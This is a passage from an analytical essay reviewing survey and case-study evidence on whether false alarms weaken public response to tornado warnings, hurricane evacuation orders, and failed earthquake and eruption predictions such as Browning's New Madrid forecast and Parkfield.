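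This is not strong evidence for the hypothesis either. Students at one university receive much the same warnings, so differences in their estimates must come mostly from memory, attitude or where they grew up. A student who distrusts authority may both rate the warnings as inaccurate and ignore them. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke also found that local myths had led students to think the city was at less risk than the surrounding countryside. That belief is a reason not to shelter that doesn't depend on false alarms.

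### Errors, trust and intended response

False alarms could change people's behaviour by reducing their trust, even when people can't say how common false alarms are. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues tested this idea in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), using a large regional survey matched to the Weather Service's records. Their 2013 conference paper of the same title describes a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions.

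Ripberger and colleagues report that people's experience of errors partly determined how accurate they thought the warning system was. People who thought it was less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to choose protective action when the survey presented a hypothetical warning. They conclude that errors reduce the Weather Service's credibility, which in turn reduces compliance with its warnings.

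Each link can be real while the whole chain has little effect. Suppose every link were a correlation of 0.3, which is stronger than most in the telephone survey. The correlation between errors and intended response would then be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03, if there were no other route between them. A sample of 4,006 is large enough to detect a correlation of 0.03, so statistical significance at each step is weak evidence of how many people would fail to shelter.

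Two of the links also look weaker in other surveys. The first depends on people's perceptions matching the actual record, but the telephone and online surveys found almost no relationship between a county's FAR and how common people thought false alarms were. The last concerns what people say they would do. When Trainor and colleagues asked about a real storm, each extra point of trust in local weather providers, on a five-point scale, was associated with 30% higher odds of taking some action, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Trust made no difference to whether people sheltered.

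Ripberger and colleagues studied both false alarms and missed events. According to Lim and colleagues, the study found that both damage trust. If so, reducing false alarms might not increase trust overall if more events are missed as a result.

A smaller study found no clear effect of false alarms on intentions to shelter. In Lindell, Huang and colleagues (2016), *Perceptions and expected immediate reactions to tornado warning polygons*, 155 students looked at imaginary warning areas on a map. They attended Texas A&M University, according to Huang, Wu and colleagues (2016), *Individuals' Responses to Tornado Warning Polygons*. Lim and colleagues report that students with more experience of false alarms were slightly less likely to expect to shelter immediately, but the correlation was very weak and not significant. With 155 people, a correlation would need to reach about 0.16 to be significant.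 The study could therefore have detected a correlation as strong as the −0.20 between county FAR and sheltering in the telephone survey, but it could easily have missed one half as strong.

### Interviews with survivors and newer surveys

Newer work has not settled the disagreement. In *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on false alarms and protective behaviour in tornadoes and found mixed results. They named no survey newer than the one from the southeastern states. They also pointed out that researchers had looked for the causes of complacency without first checking whether people were complacent.

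To find out, they interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on 22 January 2017. The first hit the town of Adel before dawn and killed 11 people, and the second hit the city of Albany that afternoon and killed five. Eleven of the 16 victims were in two mobile home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The local Weather Service office issued more than 25 tornado warnings for southern Georgia that day, which created good conditions for a cry-wolf effect or warning fatigue.

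Demuth and colleagues found little complacency. People had followed the threat as it developed, judged how it applied to them and responded. Many had no safe place to go. Researchers who recorded only whether people reached shelter would have counted those without a safe place as failing to comply, and might have blamed the earlier warnings.

The interviews show how people made their decisions, but 23 survivors are too few to show how common a cry-wolf effect is. The researchers could not interview the people who died, who may have responded differently. The researchers also defined complacency strictly, as deliberately ignoring a threat and refusing to prepare for it. Someone who took the warning seriously but waited five minutes because the last three warnings had been false would not count as complacent.

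The lack of shelter also matters for the casualty figures, because mobile home residents account for so many tornado deaths. Liu, Egnoto and Lim (2019), in *How Mobile Home Residents Understand and Respond to Tornado Warnings*, noted that little research existed on how these residents respond. In the four southeastern surveys, mobile home residents were about as likely as other people to say they had acted, and they thought false alarms were slightly less common than others did. That is some evidence against the idea that they die more often because they have stopped believing warnings.

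Armstrong's survey suggests that people may also fail to shelter in time because they need more notice than they get. In the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Armstrong helping strengthen impact of severe weather alerts*, she says people who had been through a tornado reported needing less than 15 minutes to prepare, while those who hadn't wanted more. In the five years after 2011, warnings that came in advance gave barely more than 15 minutes' notice on average. A higher threshold for issuing warnings would shorten that notice, and for people with no plan, the lost minutes could matter more than any trust gained from fewer false alarms.

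## Hurricane evacuations that proved unnecessary

A family that evacuates for a hurricane may lose several days' pay and come home to find that the storm went elsewhere, whereas sheltering from a tornado takes about half an hour. If false alarms stop people from responding, the effect should therefore be easier to see in evacuations than in sheltering. Surveys on the American coast point to a small effect at most, since the great majority of people who left for a storm that missed them left again for the next one.

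### The cost of leaving

Two or three days away from home can easily cost $1,000 in lost wages, restaurant meals and hotel bills, according to the sociologist Jeannie Haubert, whom Morgan interviewed for *Complacency Isn't the Only Reason People Don't Evacuate for Hurricanes* (2019). Half an hour in the basement costs about $6 by the earlier estimate. If a life is worth $1.5 million, as before, sheltering is worthwhile if the chance that it saves a person's life is better than 1 in 250,000. For someone who lives alone and spends $1,000 to evacuate, the chance has to be better than 1 in 1,500. More people will therefore be close to the point where leaving isn't worth it, and a modest loss of belief in the warning could keep them at home.

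The National Academies' *Hurricane Elena, Gulf Coast* (1991) reports that during the 1985 hurricane, residents of many areas of the Gulf Coast evacuated, returned home and were then told to leave again. Haubert considers two or three evacuations within a season or two too expensive for low-income families. Such a family might not follow a third order because it had run out of money, even if the first two storms had hit.

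An unnecessary evacuation can also change what people expect from the next one. When about half a million South Carolinians fled Hurricane Floyd in 1999, a 100-mile drive sometimes took more than 15 hours (Dow and Cutter, 2000, *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*). Someone who sat in that traffic may stay home next time even if she believes the forecast. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* surveyed people about an imaginary hurricane and found that one of the two strongest predictors of their intentions was whether they thought evacuating would reduce the harm to them. But people would have learned the same thing about traffic if Floyd had hit their homes, so a weaker response after a bad evacuation is not necessarily a cry-wolf effect.

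A cry-wolf effect should also be weaker for hurricanes than for tornadoes because people have days, rather than minutes, before the storm arrives. They can watch its track on television and compare it with what officials say, so they depend less on how accurate officials have been in the past.

### Bertha and Fran

In 1996 South Carolina had two unnecessary evacuations in eight weeks. Forecasters at first expected Hurricane Bertha to hit the state, and the governor ordered people to leave the coast, but Bertha hit North Carolina on 12 July. The governor ordered a similar evacuation for Hurricane Fran, which also hit North Carolina, on 5 September.

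The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter began interviewing residents less than two weeks after Fran and published their findings in *Coastal Management* in 1998. Dow described the same survey in *Crying Wolf*, a 1998 online presentation to emergency managers. The team questioned people for five to ten minutes each at the entrances of grocery and discount stores. They interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head, in the south of the state, and 143 in Myrtle Beach, in the north.

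Of these residents, 42% left for Bertha, 60% left for Fran, and 76% made the same choice both times. If everyone answered for both storms, about 21% stayed for Bertha but left for Fran, and only about 3%, or about eight people, did the reverse. That would mean roughly 93% of those who left for Bertha left again eight weeks later, after learning that they could have stayed at home.

The reasons people gave for leaving hardly changed between the storms. The governor's order and media reports mattered about equally, and other evacuees mentioned their children, pets, work or the risk of flooding. People who stayed mostly thought a hit was unlikely or would not be severe, or that their home was safe. On Hilton Head, which has only one road off the island, some people put off leaving for Bertha because of a traffic jam and then learned that the storm was heading farther north.

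Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48% said it would depend, and 21% (roughly 60 people) said no. Only "a few" of those who said no mentioned storms that had missed. One complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often." Most of the others thought their home was as safe as anywhere else, and some had to work. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran in 1996, so they could not have been reacting to a wasted trip of their own that year. The other dozen or so had left at least once.

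Dow still worried about a growing group of residents who would never leave. She put the group at almost a third of residents, but her own figures support 21%. She may have confused it with the one-third who said yes.

Comparing two storms in one season can rule out a collapse in compliance but not a modest decline. Fran was stronger and larger than Bertha throughout its approach, which gave people a good reason to leave regardless of the earlier warning. Without the false alarm, 65% or 70% might have left instead of 60%. The survey also covers only one earlier false alarm that year, so it can't show how people would respond after several.

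### Where Bertha missed and where it struck

*Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker 1997), a second survey of the same storms, reports telephone interviews with 412 people around Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, and 403 in southeastern North Carolina. The two groups can be compared because Bertha hit North Carolina, while the evacuation in South Carolina proved unnecessary. If false alarms reduce compliance, people who had left for Bertha should have been less willing to leave for Fran in South Carolina than in North Carolina.

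| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha struck) |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, among those who had stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

They were almost equally willing, with a gap of two percentage points. With 126 and 162 evacuees in the two groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from nine points lower in South Carolina to five points higher. Forecasts of Fran's landfall also moved steadily north as the storm approached, which gave South Carolinians less reason to leave and makes their 89% more impressive.

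Baker did not design the survey for this comparison. Many North Carolinians probably came home from Bertha to an undamaged house, so their evacuation may also have felt unnecessary, which would make any difference between the states harder to detect. The interviews took place in January 1997, four months after Fran and six months after Bertha, so people may have misremembered what they did. Still, the comparison deals with the main problem in Dow and Cutter's study, because Fran was stronger than Bertha in both states.

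When Baker asked people who stayed for Hurricane Fran why they had not left, fewer than 10% mentioned having evacuated unnecessarily in the past. A majority said that they felt safe, that they thought the storm would miss them or that it was not strong enough to be dangerous.

The two surveys differ on how much official orders matter. Dow concluded that orders played a limited role and that officials had lost a lot of credibility. Only 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as the most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. But her team had no measure of trust from before Bertha, so the low figure may have nothing to do with false alarms. In Baker's survey, advice or orders from elected officials were the most common reason South Carolinians gave for leaving, at 48%. Among those who understood that they had to leave, 56% left for Bertha and 70% for Fran.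 People evidently can follow an evacuation order even if they consider another source more reliable than the governor's office.

### Six storms in four years

Dow and Cutter later followed some residents through more false alarms. In 1998 they interviewed people in Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, and in 1999 they sent a questionnaire to those who had agreed to take part again. The 123 replies let them compare the same people's responses to six storms.

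| Storm | Highest wind speed (mph) | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha, July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran, September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie, August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis, August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd, September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene, October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

Bertha and Bonnie had the same top wind speed. Slightly more people evacuated for Bonnie, even though Bertha and Fran had already missed them. Far more evacuated for Floyd, after all four earlier storms had missed. Storm strength explains these numbers much better than the count of false alarms.

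The response to Irene is the one result that looks like a cry-wolf effect. Only about nine people evacuated for Irene, compared with 21 for Dennis, even though Irene's winds were slightly stronger. Floyd, with its traffic jams, came between the two storms. But the numbers are small, and Dow and Cutter do not say what officials had advised for either storm.

The people who replied were also unusually willing to evacuate. By one of the study's counts, 83% of them left for Floyd, compared with 62% of the Horry County residents in a separate telephone survey of the whole South Carolina coast. People tired of hurricane warnings may have been less likely to answer a second survey about them. The telephone survey, with 536 households, is therefore better evidence on the overall response. It found that 64% had left for Floyd, the highest rate in the state since Hurricane Hugo in 1989.

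More than 80% of people in both surveys thought the Floyd evacuation was the right decision given what was known at the time. They were more critical of officials. In the Horry County group, 27% said the governor overestimated hurricane risks and 9% said the governor underestimated them. False alarms may have contributed to that opinion, but they did not stop most of these people from leaving.

### What predicts who leaves

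Reviews of many storms give less weight to earlier false alarms than to other factors. *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) summarises Baker's 1991 review of 15 studies of 12 hurricanes. The best predictors of leaving were the area's risk level, official notices, living in a mobile home, people's own sense of risk, the storm's severity, and signs such as neighbours leaving or shops closing. The effects of past hurricane experience varied greatly from study to study.

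Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, reached similar conclusions from 38 studies of real storms and 11 of hypothetical ones. Official warnings, mobile homes, risky locations, visible storm conditions, other people's behaviour and the expectation of severe personal harm consistently predicted who would leave. Huang's dissertation contains an earlier version of this meta-analysis, with 35 studies of real storms, and gives a pooled correlation between having evacuated unnecessarily before and leaving, where 0 means no relationship.

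| Factor | Studies of real storms | Average correlation with leaving | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 16 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Living in a risk area | 19 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Owning a home | 25 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Earlier hurricane experience | 17 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.09 |
| Earlier unnecessary evacuation | 5 | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.04 |

Suppose half of all residents once evacuated unnecessarily, and half of all residents leave for the next storm. A correlation of −0.06 between the two would mean that 47% of those who had evacuated unnecessarily leave, compared with 53% of the rest. If half of residents also get an official warning, a correlation of 0.36 between getting a warning and leaving would mean that 68% of those who get one leave, compared with 32% of those who don't.

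The evidence that unnecessary evacuations have a small effect is stronger than Huang suggests. Huang treats the effect as not significantly different from zero, but four of the five studies found a negative relationship, and the fifth found no significant one. The published interval also seems too wide for an average of five studies, because Huang's formula uses the size of a typical study, about 425 people, instead of the total of about 2,100. If all five studies measured the same underlying effect, the interval would be about −0.10 to −0.02, which excludes zero. But their correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so they may have measured different effects, and allowing for that would probably widen the interval to include zero again. Huang also set a minimum of six studies for drawing meaningful conclusions, and this factor had five.

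The true effect could be larger than the average because people who evacuate unnecessarily were willing to evacuate in the first place, and willing people tend to leave again. In Baker's South Carolina sample, people who had evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha left for Fran at three times the rate of those who had stayed, presumably because they were more willing to begin with. A study that compares such groups without accounting for their prior willingness will understate any harm from false alarms. A fair comparison would be between people who left for a storm that hit and people who left for one that missed, as in the two Carolinas.

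Researchers have measured past hurricane experience in many ways, as Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues (2015) note in *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions*. This adds to the confusion, because someone who rode out a storm safely has learned something different from someone who evacuated unnecessarily. They also cite an earlier study in which trust in the accuracy of forecasts did not influence people's intentions to evacuate. If that holds for real storms, officials could lose some credibility without much drop in compliance with evacuation orders.

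### Hurricane Ike and hurricane fatigue

News reports often suggest that unnecessary evacuations make people less likely to leave the next time. Before Hurricane Ike hit Texas in September 2008, more than a million people evacuated, but by one estimate as many as 140,000 stayed, and rescuers saved almost 2,000. Live Science's *Why People Ignore Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (2008) reports that some of those who stayed remembered earlier, unnecessary evacuations and thought officials were crying wolf.

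This evidence is anecdotal, because the article gives no count of how many people stayed for that reason. The only resident quoted, a father in Galveston whose son was hurt in the flood, said only that he hadn't expected the water to rise so high. Rebecca Morss, a researcher at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, also listed a lack of money or transport, fear of looters and having survived a smaller storm as reasons for staying.

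Morss had better evidence from interviews after Hurricane Rita in 2005. People who had evacuated from parts of Texas that Rita left unharmed told her they would leave again. These were only intentions, and Morss warned that people can change their minds after a couple of years. Hurricane Ike came three years after Rita, so surveying the same evacuees would have been a good test of whether they actually left again.

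Accounts from Florida in 2026 provide no stronger evidence. *Hurricane fatigue*, a report by the Orlando television station WKMG, relies on a Tampa psychologist, Wendy Rice, who says that people can become "immune to danger" after years of urgent warnings. She also describes people who feel invincible because earlier storms did them no damage, which is closer to the near-miss effect found in laboratory experiments. She bases her view on experience with clients and may well be right about them, but the report contains no figures on how many Floridians have stopped evacuating.

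The academic review *Behavioral Fatigue* also says there are many reports of people dying because several false alarms had given them "evacuation fatigue", with examples from wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. It adds that carrying out a survival plan is exhausting in itself, but that exhaustion would follow a justified evacuation as well as an unnecessary one. Reports of deaths also can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out everyone who evacuated unnecessarily and then evacuated again when next warned.

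Hurricane Dorian in 2019 provides somewhat better evidence. Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019) reports that South Carolina again reversed traffic on Interstate 26, which the governor said the state had done "a number of times." Morgan reports a county official's estimate that only 15% to 40% of residents, depending on the area, left the evacuation zones around Myrtle Beach, well below the 62% of Horry County residents who left for Floyd. The chairman of the county council worried about complacency.

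Repeated evacuations could explain part of the drop, but so could differences between the two storms. An official's estimate during a storm is also not comparable with a survey taken afterwards. The director of the state's emergency management division told Morgan that fewer people generally evacuate for Category 1 and 2 hurricanes, the weakest on the five-point scale, than officials want. Haubert, who studied why people stayed in New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina, attributes most of their decision to money and very little to complacency.

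Newer surveys have mostly covered other questions. Roxane Cohen Silver and her colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 Florida residents before Hurricane Irma reached the state in 2017, and again four to six weeks after landfall. According to Silver's article for PreventionWeb, people's own perception of risk was the strongest predictor of whether they left. The same design would work well for false alarms if researchers surveyed the same people after a storm missed them and again after the next evacuation order. No survey of an American hurricane from 2022 to 2026 appears to have done this. Phone location data would also be more useful for studying evacuations than for studying responses to tornado warnings, because the data show who left town.

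### Cyclone warnings in Bangladesh

Trust in cyclone warnings seems to have grown in coastal Bangladesh over decades of warnings. In a survey of 362 people, *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* found that 94% trusted the warnings in 2022, compared with 54% at the time of Cyclone Gorky in 1991. The 1991 figure probably depends on what people remembered three decades later, and the survey did not measure how many warnings had proved false. It therefore can't show that false alarms are harmless, but it is evidence against the idea that trust inevitably declines as warnings accumulate.

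Only 63% of those surveyed had evacuated for the most recent severe cyclone, so at least three in ten trusted the warnings but stayed. The 18% who lived in sturdy houses and stayed in them had little reason to leave. People who had lost family members in earlier cyclones were more likely to leave.

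## Earthquake and eruption predictions that failed, and sirens sounded in error

Tornado and hurricane warnings are common enough for researchers to compare people who have had many false alarms with those who have had few. Earthquake and eruption predictions are rare and usually fail one at a time, sometimes on a date that everyone knew beforehand, as a forecast of AGI by a given year may. Most of the evidence therefore comes from reports on single cases. These can explain why people reacted as they did, but they seldom include a comparison group that had no false alarm, which researchers would need to measure how much a false alarm weakens the response to the next warning.

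### Browning's New Madrid earthquake

Iben Browning, a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology, predicted a large earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, for about 3 December 1990. He thought that unusually strong tides in the solid earth could trigger earthquakes on faults already under strain. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues trace the idea to a handwritten table of his from 1985 (*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, 1993). He never set out the prediction formally, so a group of government advisers pieced it together from his talks and newsletters. The last two rows of the table come from a memo by David Stewart, who ran an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University and had discussed the figures with Browning.

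| Earthquake predicted for about 3 December 1990 | Browning's probability |
|---|---|
| New Madrid, magnitude 6.5–7.5 | 50% |
| Tokyo, magnitude 8.2 | Over 50% |
| Hayward fault, California, magnitude 6.5–7.5 | Slightly under 50% |
| At least one of these three | 87% |
| A major earthquake somewhere between 30° and 60° north | Virtually 100% |

None of the predicted earthquakes happened. Spence and colleagues report that no earthquake of magnitude 6 or above occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

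One quiet week is weak evidence against a 50% prediction. Suppose a resident had thought there was a one in two chance that Browning's method worked, and almost no chance of a large earthquake that week if it didn't. When New Madrid stayed quiet, she should have lowered her estimate that the method worked to one in three. Counting Tokyo and California as well would have lowered it to about one in nine. The best reason to reject Browning's method, judging by his own figures, is that his near-certain claim about the northern latitudes failed.

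Nearly all seismologists had rejected the prediction in advance. In November 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that a government panel had found "absolutely no scientific basis" for it. By then many people believed Browning. Indiana University's *How the media covered the “earthquake”* recounts that a Memphis newspaper had introduced him a year earlier as a scientist who had correctly predicted the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Advertisements for a $99 video of an interview with him made the same claim and included praise from Stewart.

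People took the prediction seriously. Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance. One Red Cross chapter near St Louis almost ran out of its 230,000 preparedness guides, and the National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas held earthquake drills. On the predicted day, school closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri pupils at home, and about 30 television and radio vans were in New Madrid.

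Spence and colleagues also report that the insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. The drop may not mean that people had become less willing to respond to warnings, because many of those who wanted cover had just bought it. We also can't tell whether 50 a day was unusually low without the number of applications from an ordinary month before the prediction.

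### Surveys before and after 3 December

The sociologist John Farley ran four telephone surveys in St Louis, Cape Girardeau and Sikeston between October 1990 and May 1993. The Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998) reports that 51% of the 582 people in the October survey thought a damaging earthquake was "very likely" in the next 10 to 15 years. In February 1991, two months after the predicted date had passed, 34.6% thought so. If the second sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than six points, so the 16-point drop is almost certainly real.

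The cause of the drop is harder to establish. The New Madrid fault was no safer in February than in October, so a loss of belief in earthquakes generally would have been a mistake. But some people may have said "very likely" in October because they expected the earthquake in December. Someone who gave Browning's date a 50% chance and the rest of the period a 30% chance would have put the total at 65% before the date and 30% after it, without becoming any more sceptical about the fault.

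Publicity is another possible explanation. Farley found that news coverage of the fault fell sharply after December 1990. His first survey took place when coverage was near its height, a year after the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, so the October figure may have been the unusual one. His surveys began after the prediction, so they can't show whether it was.

By May 1993, fewer than 11% of people in the St Louis area were "very concerned" about an earthquake, compared with 20% in Cape Girardeau and about 25% in Sikeston, which are both closer to the fault. These figures don't extend the earlier trend, because they measure concern rather than how likely people thought an earthquake was. The local emergency manager told the Southeast Missourian that many households had stopped stockpiling food and let their earthquake kits deteriorate, but that could happen after any scare, including one that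 turned out to be justified.

Some of the preparation lasted, and officials said in 1998 that cities, counties and government agencies were better prepared than in 1990. The day after the predicted date, the Los Angeles Times reported that geologists and emergency planners had used the scare to teach people about the real risk from the fault. The director of New Madrid's museum said visitors had been "just hysterical" in September but calmed down once officials began holding seminars.

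A false alarm can also change people's trust in whoever passed it on. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, studied how believable people found news reports about an earthquake prediction before and after the prediction failed. Some people rated the reports more believable afterwards, some less, and some the same. A survey that reported only the average could therefore show no change even if many people had changed their ratings.

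The press and the scientists blamed each other. Martello's *Seismologists Grumble About 'Quack' Quake Predictions* quotes the geologist Max Wyss saying that seismologists were "very angry with the news media". The Southeast Missourian's *Browning, Stewart took us for ride with quake forecast* admits that the paper had accepted Stewart's credentials without question, but also faults scientists for not challenging the prediction forcefully until November. If residents also blamed the scientists, Browning's failure could have damaged trust in the seismologists who had been right about him. Farley's published figures are about earthquake risk, so they can't show whether this happened.

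### The Los Angeles predictions of 1976

Southern Californians heard three earthquake warnings in 1976. In February, scientists announced that the ground had risen across a large area and that this rise, which they called the Uplift, might precede a great earthquake. In April, the scientist James Whitcomb said that an earthquake could strike the Los Angeles area at any time in the next year, but he withdrew the statement in December. Henry Minturn, who falsely presented himself as a geophysicist, predicted an earthquake for 20 December, but none struck that day.

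Turner, Nigg and colleagues (1980), in *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California*, tracked public opinion as these warnings faded. In February 1977, 43.4% of respondents thought a damaging earthquake would definitely or probably strike southern California within a year. No such earthquake came, so many people experienced a false alarm.

If people had lost faith in prediction, they should have become less willing for government to spend money on it. The table shows the share who considered it important or very important for government to spend large sums on each measure. It combines two of the answer categories that Turner and colleagues published. The last survey followed a moderate earthquake on New Year's Day 1979.

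| Spending on | February 1977 | November–December 1978 | January 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing building safety codes | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Loans to rebuild unsafe structures | 81% | 72% | 73% |
| New systems for issuing predictions | 65% | 63% | 57% |
| Studies of earthquake prediction | 58% | 49% | 50% |

Support for prediction studies fell by nine points between early 1977 and late 1978. A general reluctance to spend public money probably explains more of this decline than a loss of faith in prediction after the failed warnings. Californians had voted in June 1978 to cut property taxes, and support for rebuilding loans, which don't depend on predicting earthquakes, fell by eight points. Support for new systems to issue predictions hardly changed.

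Turner and colleagues used the New Year's Day earthquake, a near miss, to test whether near misses lull people into a false sense of security. People became more afraid of a future earthquake, and the researchers conclude that their evidence "fairly comprehensively refutes" the idea. That conclusion is too strong, because after the near miss fewer people expected the predicted earthquake within a year, and the share who thought it very important to spend on enforcing building codes fell from 64% to 45%. Household preparedness barely changed.

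Turner and colleagues also found why people may do nothing about a warning they believe. When asked why the New Year's Day earthquake did not count as a predicted one, many people answered as if the earlier announcements were only preliminary. They expected scientists to issue a second, more urgent warning when it was time to act, though scientists had not promised one. A researcher who saw them ignore an announcement might blame earlier false alarms, when they were actually waiting for instructions.

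People also misunderstood the timing of the warnings. Whitcomb's warning covered the year starting on the day he spoke, but many people thought he had predicted the earthquake for April 1977, when that year ended. They therefore believed they were safe until then. The misunderstanding also gave the warning a single date on which it could fail.

The fable may be a poor model for failed predictions. Turner and colleagues point out that the shepherd boy knew there was no wolf, so the villagers were reacting to a liar. An honest forecaster whose prediction fails has not deceived anyone. If that difference matters, people's response to the next warning should depend on what they think of the forecaster's motives, and Browning's $99 video would damage trust more than his error. After Minturn's date passed, some newspaper items criticised the scientists who had attacked him, because it is better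 to be prepared even if no earthquake comes.

### How people remember a failed prediction

Most surveys about false alarms take place after the alarm has proved false, when people may no longer remember what they had believed. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, surveyed the same people before and after the date of a predicted disaster. A comic-book artist's dream had started a rumour that a great disaster would hit Japan on 5 July 2025, and 89% of the people in their survey had heard of it. They questioned 318 of these people on 3 July and again on 10 July, after nothing had happened.

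On 3 July, participants rated their belief in the prophecy at 2.18 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. A week later, they recalled it as 1.89. They also remembered being less anxious, stockpiling less and changing their plans less than they had reported at the time. The differences were small, at 0.16 to 0.36 standard deviations. The tornado and hurricane surveys that asked people to recall their response to an earlier warning could have the same problem, which would make them underestimate how seriously people took it.

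Sakakibara and Ozono also asked how close to 5 July a disaster would have to occur for the prophecy to count as fulfilled. Only people with more belief in the prophecy extended this period after the date had passed, and they did so by just 0.16 of a step on a five-step scale from "on the day itself" to "within a few years". Even these stronger believers were closer to disbelief than belief, because only five of the 318 had rated their belief at 5 or higher. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how committed believers respond to failure.

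It did not test how people would respond to a later warning either. Sakakibara and Ozono cite a study by Norman and colleagues of a hoax earthquake message in Ghana. Many people said they would still be willing to believe future earthquake predictions from any source, even after learning that this one was false. But these were only intentions, and a willingness to believe any source is not the same as trust in official warnings.

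### Parkfield: a failure by scientists

A US Geological Survey (USGS) prediction also failed at about the same time as Browning's. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck near Parkfield, in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was 22 years, so the next one seemed due in about 1988. Bill Bakun and Al Lindh of the USGS published a forecast based on this pattern in 1985, and the National Academies' *A Positron Named Priscilla* (1994) reports that some seismologists were 95% confident in it. Scientists filled the area with instruments to record the earthquake. The forecast window closed in 1993 without the expected earthquake, and one of magnitude 6 struck in September 2004.

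Judged only by the stated probabilities, the Parkfield failure counts more heavily against the forecasters than the New Madrid failure counts against Browning. If both forecasts were sound, the quiet years at Parkfield had a 1 in 20 chance, while the quiet week at New Madrid had a 1 in 2 chance, ten times higher.

People had better reasons to keep trusting the USGS than Browning. Its forecast was based on a record of past earthquakes that anyone could check, and it was right about the place and approximate size. The agency wrongly assumed that the earthquakes would recur at regular intervals. Almost no seismologists supported Browning's theory, and nothing he predicted for that week occurred.

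The two forecasts also called for different preparations. Schools closed and families changed their plans for the day Browning named. A window of several years gives people reason to strap down a water heater or bolt a house to its foundations, and these precautions remain useful after the window closes. Someone who prepared for the Parkfield earthquake in 1988 was still better protected when it came in 2004, so less of that effort was wasted when the forecast failed.

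Even so, scientists may have more to lose from a failed prediction than outsiders do. An article on the USGS website treats Browning as an annoyance and uses the phrase "really serious cases" only for predictions by scientists. The concern makes sense, because the public relies on the USGS for warnings and did not rely on Browning. Testing whether failed predictions reduce trust in the agency would require surveys from before and after 1993. Parkfield has only a few dozen residents, so the surveys would also have to cover larger towns nearby, where the forecast mattered less.

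### Volcanoes and the cost of caution

In August 1976 the French authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people from the slopes of La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, and kept them away for over three months. The volcano produced steam explosions, but the large eruption of magma that officials feared never came. Two prominent French scientists disagreed publicly about the decision, with Haroun Tazieff maintaining that there was no danger of such an eruption and Claude Allègre defending the evacuation.

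Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, say that later judgements found this evacuation justified. They mistakenly place it on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name, and in the same sentence date the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia to 1975. These errors don't affect their main analysis, but they are a reason not to rely on the paper for the history of the evacuation. Even if the evacuation was justified, that doesn't show that the people who spent months away from home would leave as readily again.

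The main analysis shows why so many false alarms may be worth accepting. For Whakaari, the New Zealand volcano whose 2019 eruption killed 22 people, Ardid and colleagues assume that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions causes a $20 million catastrophe. A missed eruption would therefore cost $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. The calculation assumes that people act on every alert, however many have been false, so it leaves out any cry-wolf effect.

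It also adds together losses that fall on different people. Ardid and colleagues note that closing Whakaari takes income from tour operators, while the lives saved may be those of visitors. An operator can accept that closing the island is right on average and still oppose it, because she loses income with each false alarm.

In May 1982, after a series of strong earthquakes and swelling of the ground around Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in eastern California, the USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard. No eruption followed. Many residents and business owners blamed the notice for a slump in tourism and house prices, and they turned against the scientists responsible. The national recession and the earthquakes themselves may have caused some of the slump.

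The notice was the lowest of the agency's three levels of alert. It described a possibility without giving a date, so strictly speaking it could not be a false alarm. Residents could still resent it without disbelieving it. A hotel owner, for example, may oppose the next notice because she expects her guests to take it seriously. If so, scientists lose local support because people respond to their warnings, which is close to the opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

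### The dam sirens at Carnation

A warning can also be false because someone or something set it off by mistake, without a forecast. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, lies below a dam whose failure could send a 30-foot wave into the town. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the town's warning siren gave eight false alarms in four years.

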